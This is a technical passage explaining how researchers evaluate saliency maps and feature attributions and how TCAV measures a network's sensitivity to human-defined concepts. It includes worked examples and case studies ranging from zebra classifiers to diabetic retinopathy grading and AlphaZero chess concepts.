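All these methods produce pictures that look reasonable, but people who judged saliency maps in the captioned-photograph experiment did little better than chance. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested the methods without relying on human judgement. The test assumes that a map explaining what a network has learned should change if the learning is destroyed.

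The researchers ran two tests, using photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and redrew the maps at each stage. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images.

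| Method | After randomising weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more scattered regions |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Looked similar, but the signs were scrambled | Signs changed, but the object was still visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changed | Still highlighted most of the digit |

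Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to add detail, also stayed the same when the weights were random. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result because the method multiplies by the input. If you multiply a picture of a white digit on a black background by random numbers, you can still see the digit. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had already made this point in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. When they kept the signs and left out pixels that score zero because they match the baseline, the attributions for a trained network and a random one were uncorrelated. Someone looking at an unsigned heat map could still mistake one network for the other.

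Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned this test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that a digit is the only thing in its image, so the maps for trained and random networks might both highlight it for good reason. They designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network would differ from a random network's map. In one task, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random one. The plain gradient also passed.

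Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test favours noisy maps. A method scores higher the less its maps resemble each other before and after randomisation, so a method that produces pure noise scores well. Faithful maps should keep some resemblance. For example, if a network's lower layers do not respond to a patch of plain lake in an image, the upper layers cannot use that patch, whatever their weights, so it should stay dark on the map. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain or integrated gradients, although it had ranked below them in the sanity checks.

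The two rankings may be compatible. Covering an object's outline could harm almost any classifier, so even a map that does not depend on the weights might predict the damage well. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) keeps the principle that explanations should depend on the weights but proposes two repairs, one that averages out noise through repeated sampling and one that avoids the biased similarity measures. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

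Someone who inherits a model and knows its architecture can run the weight test by building an untrained network of the same design and comparing the two networks' maps. They usually can't run the label test because it requires the training data.

### Deletion tests

Most recent evaluations use deletion. The analyst removes parts of the image one step at a time, starting with those the map scores highest, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the confidence curve. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-scoring parts first.

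Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran both tests on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. Grad-CAM was among the two best methods, but its lead over a random ranking depended on how the researchers removed patches:

| Ranking of patches | Area when patches turn black | Area when the model ignores patches |
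|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

Black patches looked so unlike a real scan that they disrupted the model's predictions wherever they were placed, and a random ranking did almost as well as the best method. Making the transformer skip the patches showed clear differences between the methods, but this requires permission to intervene during a run. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM meant to be more faithful, did worse than the original. The model was right on only 57% of test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues do not know whether the methods would rank the same way on stronger models. They did not test plain or integrated gradients.

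Grad-CAM also did well on a sign-language classifier in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026). Its deletion score over 200 images was 0.081, compared with 0.211 for random deletion. Grad-CAM++, a variant that drew sharper maps around the fingers, scored 0.110. The sharper maps left out parts of the hand that the network was using.

The theoretical advantage of integrated gradients shows up less clearly in tests. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares methods on pixel flipping, a kind of deletion test in which lower scores are better. Plain gradients scored 5.91, integrated gradients 5.83 and SmoothGrad 5.17, and the confidence intervals for the first two overlap. Results are weaker still for networks that classify nodes in a graph, such as products linked by shared buyers. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tested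 gradient maps on eight kinds of model, and the maps consistently picked out important links better than chance for only a few of them.

Nobody knows what the correct map is, so no test can compare a map with it. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that checking whether a map falls on the labelled object penalises a faithful map if the classifier relies on the background, while deletion tests, which remove parts of the image, use images unlike any the model has seen. An analyst should therefore test maps on the model in question, include a random ranking for comparison, and remove parts of the image in more than one way.

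### Impossibility theorems

Completeness sounds reassuring, but it can leave out what a user most wants to know. Consider three models with one feature, each with an output of 0 at the baseline $x=0$ and 1 at the input $x=2$:

- $f(x)=x/2$, which is rising at $x=2$
- $f(x)=\min(x,1)$, which is flat there
- $f(x)=\min(x,\,3-x)$, which is falling there

With only one feature, a complete method must give it the whole difference, so the attribution is 1 for all three models. A user cannot tell from that number whether raising $x$ a little would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

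Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem extends to models with many features. Their result covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

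The proof makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, as a black image or a set of training examples usually does. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

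Now suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with income near this applicant" and "it falls". The user applies some rule $h$ that looks only at the attributions. Its specificity is the probability that it accepts the first hypothesis when that is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it accepts the second when that is true, each taken for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

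$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}(h)$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so no rule based on these attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

This result against SHAP may be a worst case that training never produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the simple family $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn at random and under certain conditions on the baseline, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope at $x=1$ between 25% and 50% of the time.

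They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image experiments treated single pixels as features. This is a harsh test because people read saliency maps by region.

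These results matter because people do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. But a feature with an attribution of zero can still affect the output, for instance if its effects at different values cancel out.

The theorem does not invalidate the attributions as a way to divide up the difference from the baseline. It also leaves several ways to learn how a model would respond to a change. If the model is linear, every method in the experiments gives the right answer. For a small enough change, the plain gradient is reliable even where SHAP and integrated gradients are not. An analyst can also always make the change and run the model, though getting a guarantee this way takes many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues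 calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence over 90% of the time with no false alarms.

### Larger changes

The gradient is guaranteed to be accurate only for tiny changes to the input, and people usually ask about larger ones. An applicant wants to know what another £5,000 of income would do, and a doctor wants to know what the model would predict without the lesion. The gradient of $\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$ is zero, which implies that lowering $x$ by 1.5 will have no effect, but the output falls by 0.5.

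Madsen and colleagues argue that a gradient is useful for predicting the effect of a larger change only if the model is approximately linear over that change, and that ordinary training does not encourage such linearity. They work for Guide Labs, which is developing language models with interpretability built into training, so they have an interest in this argument. But the mathematical point is sound, and the problem is especially difficult for the user of an inherited model because the remedies involve changing the model.

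*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, combines a smoothing filter inside the network with adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to fool it. Kokhlikyan and colleagues got more reliable maps by replacing the network's zeroing steps with smoother functions. A user with a copy of the weights could make the same replacement, but would then be explaining a slightly different model.

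The user can measure the gradient's error by comparing the predicted effect, which is the gradient multiplied by the planned change, with the actual effect of running the model on the altered input. But running the model gives the actual effect without the gradient, so for larger changes, gradients are most useful for choosing which of many possible changes to try.

### Influence functions

Gradients can also link a prediction to the training data. An influence function uses gradients with respect to the weights to estimate, without retraining the model, how a prediction would change if one training example had counted slightly less during training. A hospital could use it to look for mislabelled training scans that contributed to a wrong diagnosis.

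This requires the training examples, which the user of an inherited model often lacks. Madsen and colleagues use a simpler method that retrieves the training examples whose internal representations are most similar to the output's. It also needs the training data, and they stress that it measures similarity, not influence. A user without that data could search their own examples in the same way, but would find only cases that the model represents similarly, not the training examples that led to the prediction.

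## How TCAV tests a concept

A saliency map may show that a zebra's flank affected the prediction, but not whether the network responded to the stripes, the colour or the outline. TCAV also uses gradients, but to measure how fast a class's logit changes as a layer's activation moves in a direction that represents a concept. The user defines the concept with examples.

Kim and colleagues designed the method to meet four goals:

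- Users should need little or no expertise in machine learning.
- They should be able to test any concept, including ones nobody considered when training the model.
- The method should work without retraining or modifying the model.
- It should give one number for a whole class or set of inputs.

The third goal matters most to the user of an inherited model. The only training TCAV involves is that of small classifiers that take the model's activations as input.

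### From examples to a vector

To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the analyst collects photographs of striped things, such as shirts and awnings, and a second set of random photographs. Kim told Quanta Magazine that a user might start with about 20 concept examples, and some of the original experiments used 30 images from a search engine. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) compares different numbers and recommends at least 60. The examples have to be in the same medium as the model's inputs, which rules out some concepts. Kim's example is love, which is hard to show in pictures.

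The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activation $f_l(x)$ at a chosen layer $l$. If the layer produces a stack of grids, the analyst flattens it into one long list of numbers. A linear classifier then looks for a vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that, as far as possible,

$$w\cdot f_l(x)+b>0\ \text{ for concept examples},\qquad w\cdot f_l(x)+b\le 0\ \text{ for random ones.}$$

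The vector $w$ is at right angles to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the concept examples. Dividing it by its length gives the concept activation vector (CAV):

$$v_C^l=\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

A layer can have 100,000 values, while the analyst may have only 120 photographs. With so many more values than photographs, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups, even random ones, so perfect accuracy on the photographs used for fitting is not evidence that the layer represents the concept. Kim and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on examples they had held back. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives 80–95% as the typical accuracy. If accuracy on held-back examples is low, the layer may not represent the concept in a way that a flat boundary can separate, and the analyst should try another layer or better examples.

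High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about stripes. The network may not use that information to score zebras, so TCAV also needs the gradient.

### Concept sensitivity

The concept sensitivity of an input $x$ is the rate at which the logit for class $k$ changes as the activation moves along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{h_{l,k}\bigl(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l\bigr)-h_{l,k}\bigl(f_l(x)\bigr)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}\bigl(f_l(x)\bigr)\cdot v_C^l$$

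Here $h_{l,k}$ is the part of the network between layer $l$ and the logit. The expression on the right multiplies each value in the gradient by the matching value in the CAV and adds the products. Li explains in *Detecting Concepts* that the sum is positive when the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees, and negative when the angle is greater.

Suppose a layer produces two values, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The activations of the striped photographs average (3, 1) and those of the random photographs average (1, 1). The averages differ by (2, 0), so if both sets spread equally in all directions, the unit CAV is (1, 0).

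Suppose also that the rest of the network computes the zebra logit as $a_1\times a_2$. The gradient is then $(a_2, a_1)$, and multiplying it by the CAV gives a sensitivity of $a_2$. The analyst tests four zebra photographs:

| Activation | Zebra logit | Gradient | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | (2, 2) | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| (4, 0.3) | 1.2 | (0.3, 4) | 0.3 |
| (2, −0.5) | −1 | (−0.5, 2) | −0.5 |

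The negative activation value is possible if the analyst reads the layer before the network sets negative results to zero.

Sensitivity is different from the amount of the concept in the photograph. The photograph with activation (4, 0.3) lies furthest in the striped direction, yet its sensitivity is only 0.3. The other three have the same $a_1$, but their sensitivities range from −0.5 to 2.

### The TCAV score

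The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs whose concept sensitivity is positive. With $X_k$ for the set of inputs in class $k$,

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{\bigl|\{x\in X_k:S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}\bigr|}{|X_k|}$$

Three of the four zebras have positive sensitivity, so the score is 0.75.

The sensitivities of 2 and 0.3 count equally because both are positive. Changing the 2 to 200 would leave the score at 0.75, but changing the 0.3 to −0.3 would lower it to 0.5. A sensitivity of zero counts the same as a negative one. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a score of 0 could therefore mean either that the concept lowers the logit for every input or that it has no effect on any of them.

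By the formula, the TCAV score is the share of inputs for which a concept raises the class's logit. People often read it as the size of the concept's effect. Kim encouraged this reading in the interview by saying that TCAV measures how much the probability of a cancer prediction increases when the user adds labelled pictures of a concept, and that this gives a number between zero and one. If stripes score 0.9 and grass scores 0.6 for the class "zebra", stripes raise the logit for more of the photographs, but grass could still have the larger effect on the photographs where it raises the logit. A concept can also have large effects and a score that looks neutral. For example, sensitivities of 2, 2, −2 and −2 give a score of 0.5.

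An analyst who wants to know how large the sensitivities are can report them directly. In the example, they average 0.7. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could account for size, and Schnoor and colleagues propose one that gives each input a fraction between 0 and 1, close to one half when its sensitivity is near zero. But averages of raw sensitivities are hard to compare across layers, because a step of length 1 is a large change in a layer whose values are around 1 and a tiny change in one whose values are around 100.

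A positive sensitivity also doesn't guarantee that the probability of "zebra" rises. That probability depends on all the logits, so it can fall if stripes raise the tiger logit faster than the zebra logit. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, avoid this problem by moving the activation a fixed distance along the CAV and measuring the change in the class's probability.

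### Layers close to the output

In the example, sensitivity varied between photographs because the rest of the network multiplied two values together. If the rest of the network only takes a weighted sum, every input has the same gradient:

$$h_{l,k}(a)=u\cdot a+c\quad\Rightarrow\quad\nabla h_{l,k}(a)=u\quad\Rightarrow\quad S_{C,k,l}(x)=u\cdot v_C^l\ \text{ for every }x$$

The sensitivities are then either all positive or all non-positive, so the score can only be 1 or 0. If the zebra logit were $3a_1-a_2$ instead of $a_1\times a_2$, the gradient would be (3, −1) for every photograph. With a CAV of (1, 0), every sensitivity would be 3 and the score would be 1. With a CAV of (0, 1), every sensitivity would be −1 and the score would be 0.

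Many image classifiers, including one that Nicolson and colleagues built for their experiments, end by averaging each channel and taking a weighted sum. Both steps are linear, so the score for the layer just before them must be 0 or 1. Pfau and colleagues found that scores were more extreme in layers closer to the output, and gave this linearity as the reason.

A score of 1 at such a layer is no stronger evidence than the result from a single zebra, because every photograph in the class gives the same result. The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect, since $u\cdot v_C^l$ may be only just above zero. Averages over several CAVs are easy to misread here too. If 400 of 500 CAVs score 1 and the rest score 0, the average of 0.8 is the share of CAVs with a positive effect, not the share of photographs. For any one CAV, the effect has the same direction in every photograph.

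### The significance test

A classifier will produce a vector even if the "concept" examples are random pictures, and that vector will have a TCAV score. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues typically train 500, each with the same concept examples and a new batch of random ones. If the concept is meaningful, the CAVs' scores should be consistent.

They then apply a two-sided t-test, which checks whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. For $R$ runs with average score $\bar T$ and standard deviation $s$, the test statistic is

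$$t=\frac{\bar T-0.5}{s/\sqrt R}$$

Suppose the scores average 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 500 runs, $t$ is about 3, which is strong evidence of a difference from 0.5, but with 10 runs it is only about 0.4, which is little evidence. A concept can therefore pass with an average score very close to 0.5 if the analyst does enough runs.

Testing several hypotheses makes a false positive more likely, so Kim and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They divide by two, which would lower a threshold of 0.05 to 0.025. Li divides by the number of concepts tested, so an analyst who tries 20 concepts would need a p-value below 0.0025.

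Later descriptions replace the fixed value of 0.5 with scores from random CAVs. The analyst makes a random CAV by training a classifier to separate one set of random examples from another. Kim described the test this way in the interview, saying that it rejects a concept vector that has the same effect on the model as a random one. Nicolson and colleagues compare the two groups of scores with Welch's t-test, which allows them to have different variances:

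$$t=\frac{\bar T_C-\bar T_R}{\sqrt{s_C^2/n_C+s_R^2/n_R}}$$

Here $C$ marks the concept CAVs and $R$ the random ones. The test normally uses 30 CAVs for each concept and requires a p-value below 0.01.

The two versions usually have a similar baseline. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) gives 0.5 as the expected score for random examples, which follows from symmetry. Swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV, which reverses the sign of every sensitivity and turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3. Since either order is equally likely, the scores average 0.5. The average falls below 0.5 if many sensitivities are exactly zero, because zeros count as not positive in both directions. Comparing with scores from actual random CAVs accounts for this.

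Pfau and colleagues use a permutation test instead of the t-test, which they found unreliable. They shuffle the labels on the concept examples and their counterexamples, train a new vector, and repeat this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the real vector's score, so 10 out of 500 gives a p-value of 0.02.

The number of runs varies a lot in practice. Li recommends at least 10 random sets. The example in the instructions for Kim and colleagues' code uses two, which is enough to show that the software works but too few for a useful test.

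In the original test, every run uses the same concept examples. If all the striped photographs show shirts, all 500 CAVs may point partly towards shirts, and their scores could still agree closely. Passing the test shows that the score is consistent for those examples, but not that the CAV represents only stripes.

### Relative CAVs

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions. To distinguish them, Kim and colleagues train the classifier to separate one concept from the other instead of from random examples. If $P_C$ and $P_D$ are the two sets of concept examples, the classifier separates $f_l(P_C)$ from $f_l(P_D)$, and the unit normal to its decision boundary is the relative CAV, $v_{C,D}^l$. To compare more than two concepts, the analyst trains a classifier to separate each one from all the others, such as stripes from a mixture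 of dots and mesh. Many of the original experiments used relative CAVs.

A relative score can be very different from an ordinary one. In the worked example, suppose the activations of dotted photographs average (1, 3). Against random photographs, dots have a CAV of (0, 1) and a sensitivity of $a_1$. This sensitivity is positive for all four zebras, so dots score 1, compared with 0.75 for stripes.

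The relative CAV for stripes against dots points along (3, 1) − (1, 3) = (2, −2), or about (0.71, −0.71) at unit length. The sensitivity is now $0.71(a_2-a_1)$:

- (2, 2): 0
- (2, 1): −0.71
- (4, 0.3): −2.62
- (2, −0.5): −1.77

None of these is positive, so stripes score 0 relative to dots, even though they score 0.75 against random photographs. Both scores are correct, because the ordinary score describes the effect of adding stripes, while the relative score describes the effect of making an activation more striped and less dotted. A report of a relative score should therefore name the comparison concepts.

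### Ways to compute a CAV

Any method that gives a direction from the random examples to the concept examples can supply a CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, report that the original code uses a linear support vector machine by default and also offers logistic regression. Write $a_i$ for the activation of example $i$, and $\mu_C$ and $\mu_R$ for the average activations of the concept and random examples. The four main methods find $w$ as follows:

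- Logistic regression models the probability that an example shows the concept as $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot a_i+b)})$. It chooses the $w$ and $b$ that make the correct labels most probable, with a penalty for large weights.
- A linear support vector machine minimises $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2+\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot a_i+b)\bigr)$, where $y_i$ is 1 for concept examples and −1 for random ones. The sum penalises examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large weights.
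- Difference of means uses $w=\mu_C-\mu_R$.
- FastCAV uses $w=\mu_C-\mu_{C\cup R}$, where $\mu_{C\cup R}$ is the average of all the examples together.

The last two methods give the same CAV. With $n_C$ concept examples and $n_R$ random ones,

$$\mu_C-\mu_{C\cup R}=\frac{n_R}{n_C+n_R}\,(\mu_C-\mu_R)$$

The fraction changes only the vector's length, so scaling the vector to length 1 removes the difference. In the worked example with equal numbers of photographs, the overall average is (2, 1), and (3, 1) − (2, 1) again gives (1, 0).

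FastCAV is faster than fitting a classifier because it only computes averages. In tests by Schmalwasser and colleagues on large image models, it was on average 46.4 times faster than a support vector machine. For ResNet-50, a common image classifier, one CAV took 1.1 seconds instead of 135. At those speeds, 500 runs for one concept at one layer would take about nine minutes instead of nearly 19 hours.

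Schmalwasser and colleagues also show when averaging should give the same direction as a fitted classifier. A standard method called Fisher's linear discriminant uses

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_C-\mu_R)$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the activation values vary together within each set. If they vary independently and by equal amounts, $\Sigma^{-1}$ only changes the length of the vector, and the discriminant points the same way as the difference of means. Schmalwasser and colleagues connect the discriminant to the support vector machine through an earlier result and describe the assumptions as strong.

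The match can fail when activation values rise and fall together. Suppose $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the worked example vary equally but have a correlation of 0.6 within each set. The discriminant then points along about (0.86, −0.51), because subtracting some of $a_2$ cancels part of their shared variation and separates the sets better. Logistic regression would learn roughly the same direction if the activations followed bell curves and there were plenty of examples. The sensitivity becomes $0.86a_2-0.51a_1$, which is positive only for the zebra at (2, 2). The score therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.25, even though the model, the averages and the zebras are unchanged.

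Real CAVs from the two methods differ about as much as the two vectors in the worked example, which have a cosine similarity of 0.86. This measure is 1 when vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that it averaged between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the model. The effect on real scores seems to be smaller than in the example. When Schmalwasser and colleagues ran TCAV on the classifier GoogLeNet with both methods, they reached similar conclusions about which textures mattered for ladybirds. An analyst should still name the method used, and FastCAV is so quick that trying a second method takes little extra time.

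The sensitivity calculation can also vary. Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that its version of TCAV uses the layer's gradients by default but accepts other attribution methods. With another method, the result is no longer the score that Kim and colleagues defined.

### What the user must have

To run TCAV, the user needs:

- examples of the concept, and random examples or examples of another concept to compare them with
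- inputs from the class in question
- the activations of the concept and comparison examples at the chosen layer
- the gradient of the class logit with respect to that layer's activation, for each of the class inputs

A user can test a concept without the model's training data, even if the model's developers never labelled that concept. Kim and colleagues tested the image classifier Inception V3 for sensitivity to race and gender, although its training data had no labels for either.

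TCAV's formulas don't require the training data, though some descriptions of the method use it. Wenkmann and Garreau take the random examples from it, and Kim and colleagues' diagram shows class inputs from it. The user of an inherited model can instead collect examples to test it, called an audit set, with zebra photographs and random pictures of the kind the model normally receives. The score then describes the zebras in the audit set. If they all live in zoos, it may not hold for photographs taken in the wild. The random pictures also need to be chosen carefully, because Nicolson and colleagues found that different comparison examples can substantially change what a CAV represents.

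The gradients depend on the class inputs and the layer, but not on the CAV, so an analyst can reuse them for every concept and every run of the significance test. With 200 zebra photographs, the analyst needs 200 gradient calculations for each layer. Once the analyst has the activations and gradients, an ordinary computer can do the remaining calculations.

Without gradients, the analyst would have to nudge the activation and rerun the rest of the network for each pair of photograph and CAV, or 100,000 runs for 200 photographs and 500 CAVs.

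TCAV requires the part of the model after the chosen layer to have a usable gradient, which rules out a random forest, because its output changes in jumps. The model does not have to be an image classifier, or even have classes, as long as it produces a number that the analyst can differentiate. Wenkmann and Garreau applied the method to text and tables, and to CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. For CLIP, they replaced the zebra logit with the model's similarity score between a zebra photograph and the words "a photo of a zebra".

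## What concept tests have found in trained models

TCAV is hard to check because people use it when they don't know what a network relies on. A network could score highly for stripes in zebras, as common sense predicts, and still recognise zebras in some other way. Researchers can get stronger evidence by training a network to depend on a particular feature, or by changing the feature in an input and measuring the effect on the output. The experiments below with captioned photographs and artificial shapes provide this kind of evidence. Most of the other findings match what researchers or experts expected, and few have been checked independently.

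### GoogLeNet and Inception V3

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They took photographs of each concept from research datasets and an image search engine. They used relative CAVs, so each score measures a concept against others of its kind.

| Class | Concept with a high score | Why the researchers expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | Red | Common sense |
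| Zebra | Striped | Common sense |
| Dogsled | Siberian husky | Common sense |
| Dumbbell | Arms | A picture generated from a network's idea of a dumbbell had shown an arm holding it |
| Ping-pong ball | One racial group | An earlier study had noticed the association |
| Apron | Female | They suspected gender bias |

Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures of each concept in their dumbbell test. They did not check the race and gender results by altering the race or gender of people in photographs to see whether the predictions changed.

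At a middle layer of GoogLeNet, dots had a high score for zebras, but the significance test rejected the result because the score was not consistent enough across runs. Wherever the CAVs passed, stripes ranked as the most important texture. Repeating the runs is a sensible precaution, since Wenkmann and Garreau warn that the same concept test can give 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. Still, Kim and colleagues judged the dotted result spurious because zebras have stripes, and they had not found out what that layer responds to.

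The race concept had a stronger effect on "ping-pong ball" in layers nearer the output, while stripes affected "zebra" in earlier layers. Kim and colleagues took this to mean that the concepts act in different layers. Part of the difference may come from the method, because scores for any concept tend to become more extreme near the output.

They also checked whether the vectors represented the intended concepts. First, they measured how accurately the classifiers behind the CAVs separated held-back examples. Colours were easy to separate at every layer, and objects and people became easier to separate in later ones, which fits earlier research on image networks. They then ranked new photographs by their similarity to a CAV. Among pictures of stripes, pinstripes were the most similar to the CAV for "CEO", probably because the example CEOs wore suits. The vector therefore reflected clothing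 as well as the job, and analysts could use the same ranking to look for such biases in their own examples.

A small experiment in the paper's appendix used images altered to fool the network. The network was at least 99% confident that each showed a zebra, although one was essentially random noise and another was a photograph of something else with invisible changes. Their TCAV scores had a different distribution from those of real zebras, so unusual scores might help flag such attacks, though Kim and colleagues did not test this.

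### Captioned photographs

To test against an approximately known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on the captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers described earlier. The captions for each network had a different noise level, which is the chance that a random word replaced the correct caption.

The researchers used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions as the ground truth. For TCAV, they made one CAV from photographs of the object and another from images of captions, in which they shuffled all the other pixels so that only the words were readable.

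The TCAV scores agreed with the accuracy results. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the picture concept had the higher score in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the picture concept's score both increased with the amount of noise.

This is the best evidence in the original paper, although it covers only four networks and Kim and colleagues give no numerical measure of how closely the scores matched. The ground truth is also approximate, because a network that is accurate without captions might still use a caption when there is one. Finally, a caption is easy to separate from a picture, whereas many concepts that matter in practice, such as age and grey hair, usually occur together.

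The 50 people who judged saliency maps saw maps from two of these networks, one trained with no noise and one with 100% noise. Half the maps used integrated gradients and half used SmoothGrad. Each person completed six tasks, one for each combination of object and map type. In each task they looked at four photographs with their maps, then gave their ratings.

Participants did barely better than chance overall, and in more than half of the conditions they either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or rated the wrong one higher. For cabs with no caption noise, participants thought the caption mattered more, although the network relied mainly on the picture. The two types of map never both led people to the right answer in the same condition.

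The study shows that people misread the maps, but it doesn't show whether they would read TCAV scores correctly, because nobody in it saw any. TCAV also had the advantage that the researchers knew to test for captions. An analyst who had not thought of captions would not have made a CAV for them.

### Diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues also tested a model that predicts the severity grade of diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. Doctors grade the disease from 0 (absent) to 4 (most severe) by looking for particular signs in photographs of the retina. At level 4, the TCAV scores matched medical criteria, with high scores for the relevant signs and a low score for an irrelevant one.

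At level 1, microaneurysms had a high score, as expected, but so did HMA, a concept covering aneurysms that doctors associate with level 2. The model also often graded level 1 cases as level 2, and Kim and colleagues suggest that HMA's high score could help explain this error. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance at level 1.

TCAV can reveal a possible fault but cannot correct it, because that would mean changing the model. A hospital that inherited the model could report the problem to the developer and have doctors recheck the level 2 grades.

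The score is also only indirect evidence that HMA causes the error. A high score at level 1 means that HMA raises the level 1 logit, which by itself would make a grade of 1 more likely. HMA could still cause the error by raising the level 2 logit faster, but TCAV scores do not measure that. A better test would be to edit the aneurysms out of misgraded photographs and run the model on them again.

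### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it could not have copied human concepts from human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes similar to CAVs to look for such concepts in its network.

The researchers defined each concept with a short program that calculates its value for any chess position. Some of these programs came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers wrote another 116. They took the positions from 100,000 recorded human games. They trained most probes on 100,000 positions, with fewer for rare concepts, and tested each one on 30,000 others.

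Each layer of the network produces 16,384 values. For concepts measured on a scale, the score was

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_m(c_m-\hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m(c_m-\bar c)^2}$$

where $c_m$ is the concept's true value in position $m$, $\hat c_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ is the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the study, reports that probes predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers of a well-trained network. Probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. They failed on some other concepts, many of them about pawns.

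As controls, the researchers trained probes on the raw board position, on an untrained network and on random labels. The probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere. Many concepts scored low on the raw board and the untrained network, so training must have made that information easier for a probe to read.

In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and White could take Black's queen in all 12. McGrath and colleagues think AlphaZero's network looks slightly ahead during exchanges of pieces, while Stockfish does that in a separate search.

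None of this shows that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose its moves. As a first step, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's estimate of who would win, $v$, from a list of concept values $c$:

$$\hat v=\tanh(w\cdot c+b)$$

When $c$ contained only the differences in piece counts, the weights $w$ settled near the values chess players give the pieces. With broader concepts in $c$, material became important early in training, followed by king safety, threats and mobility.

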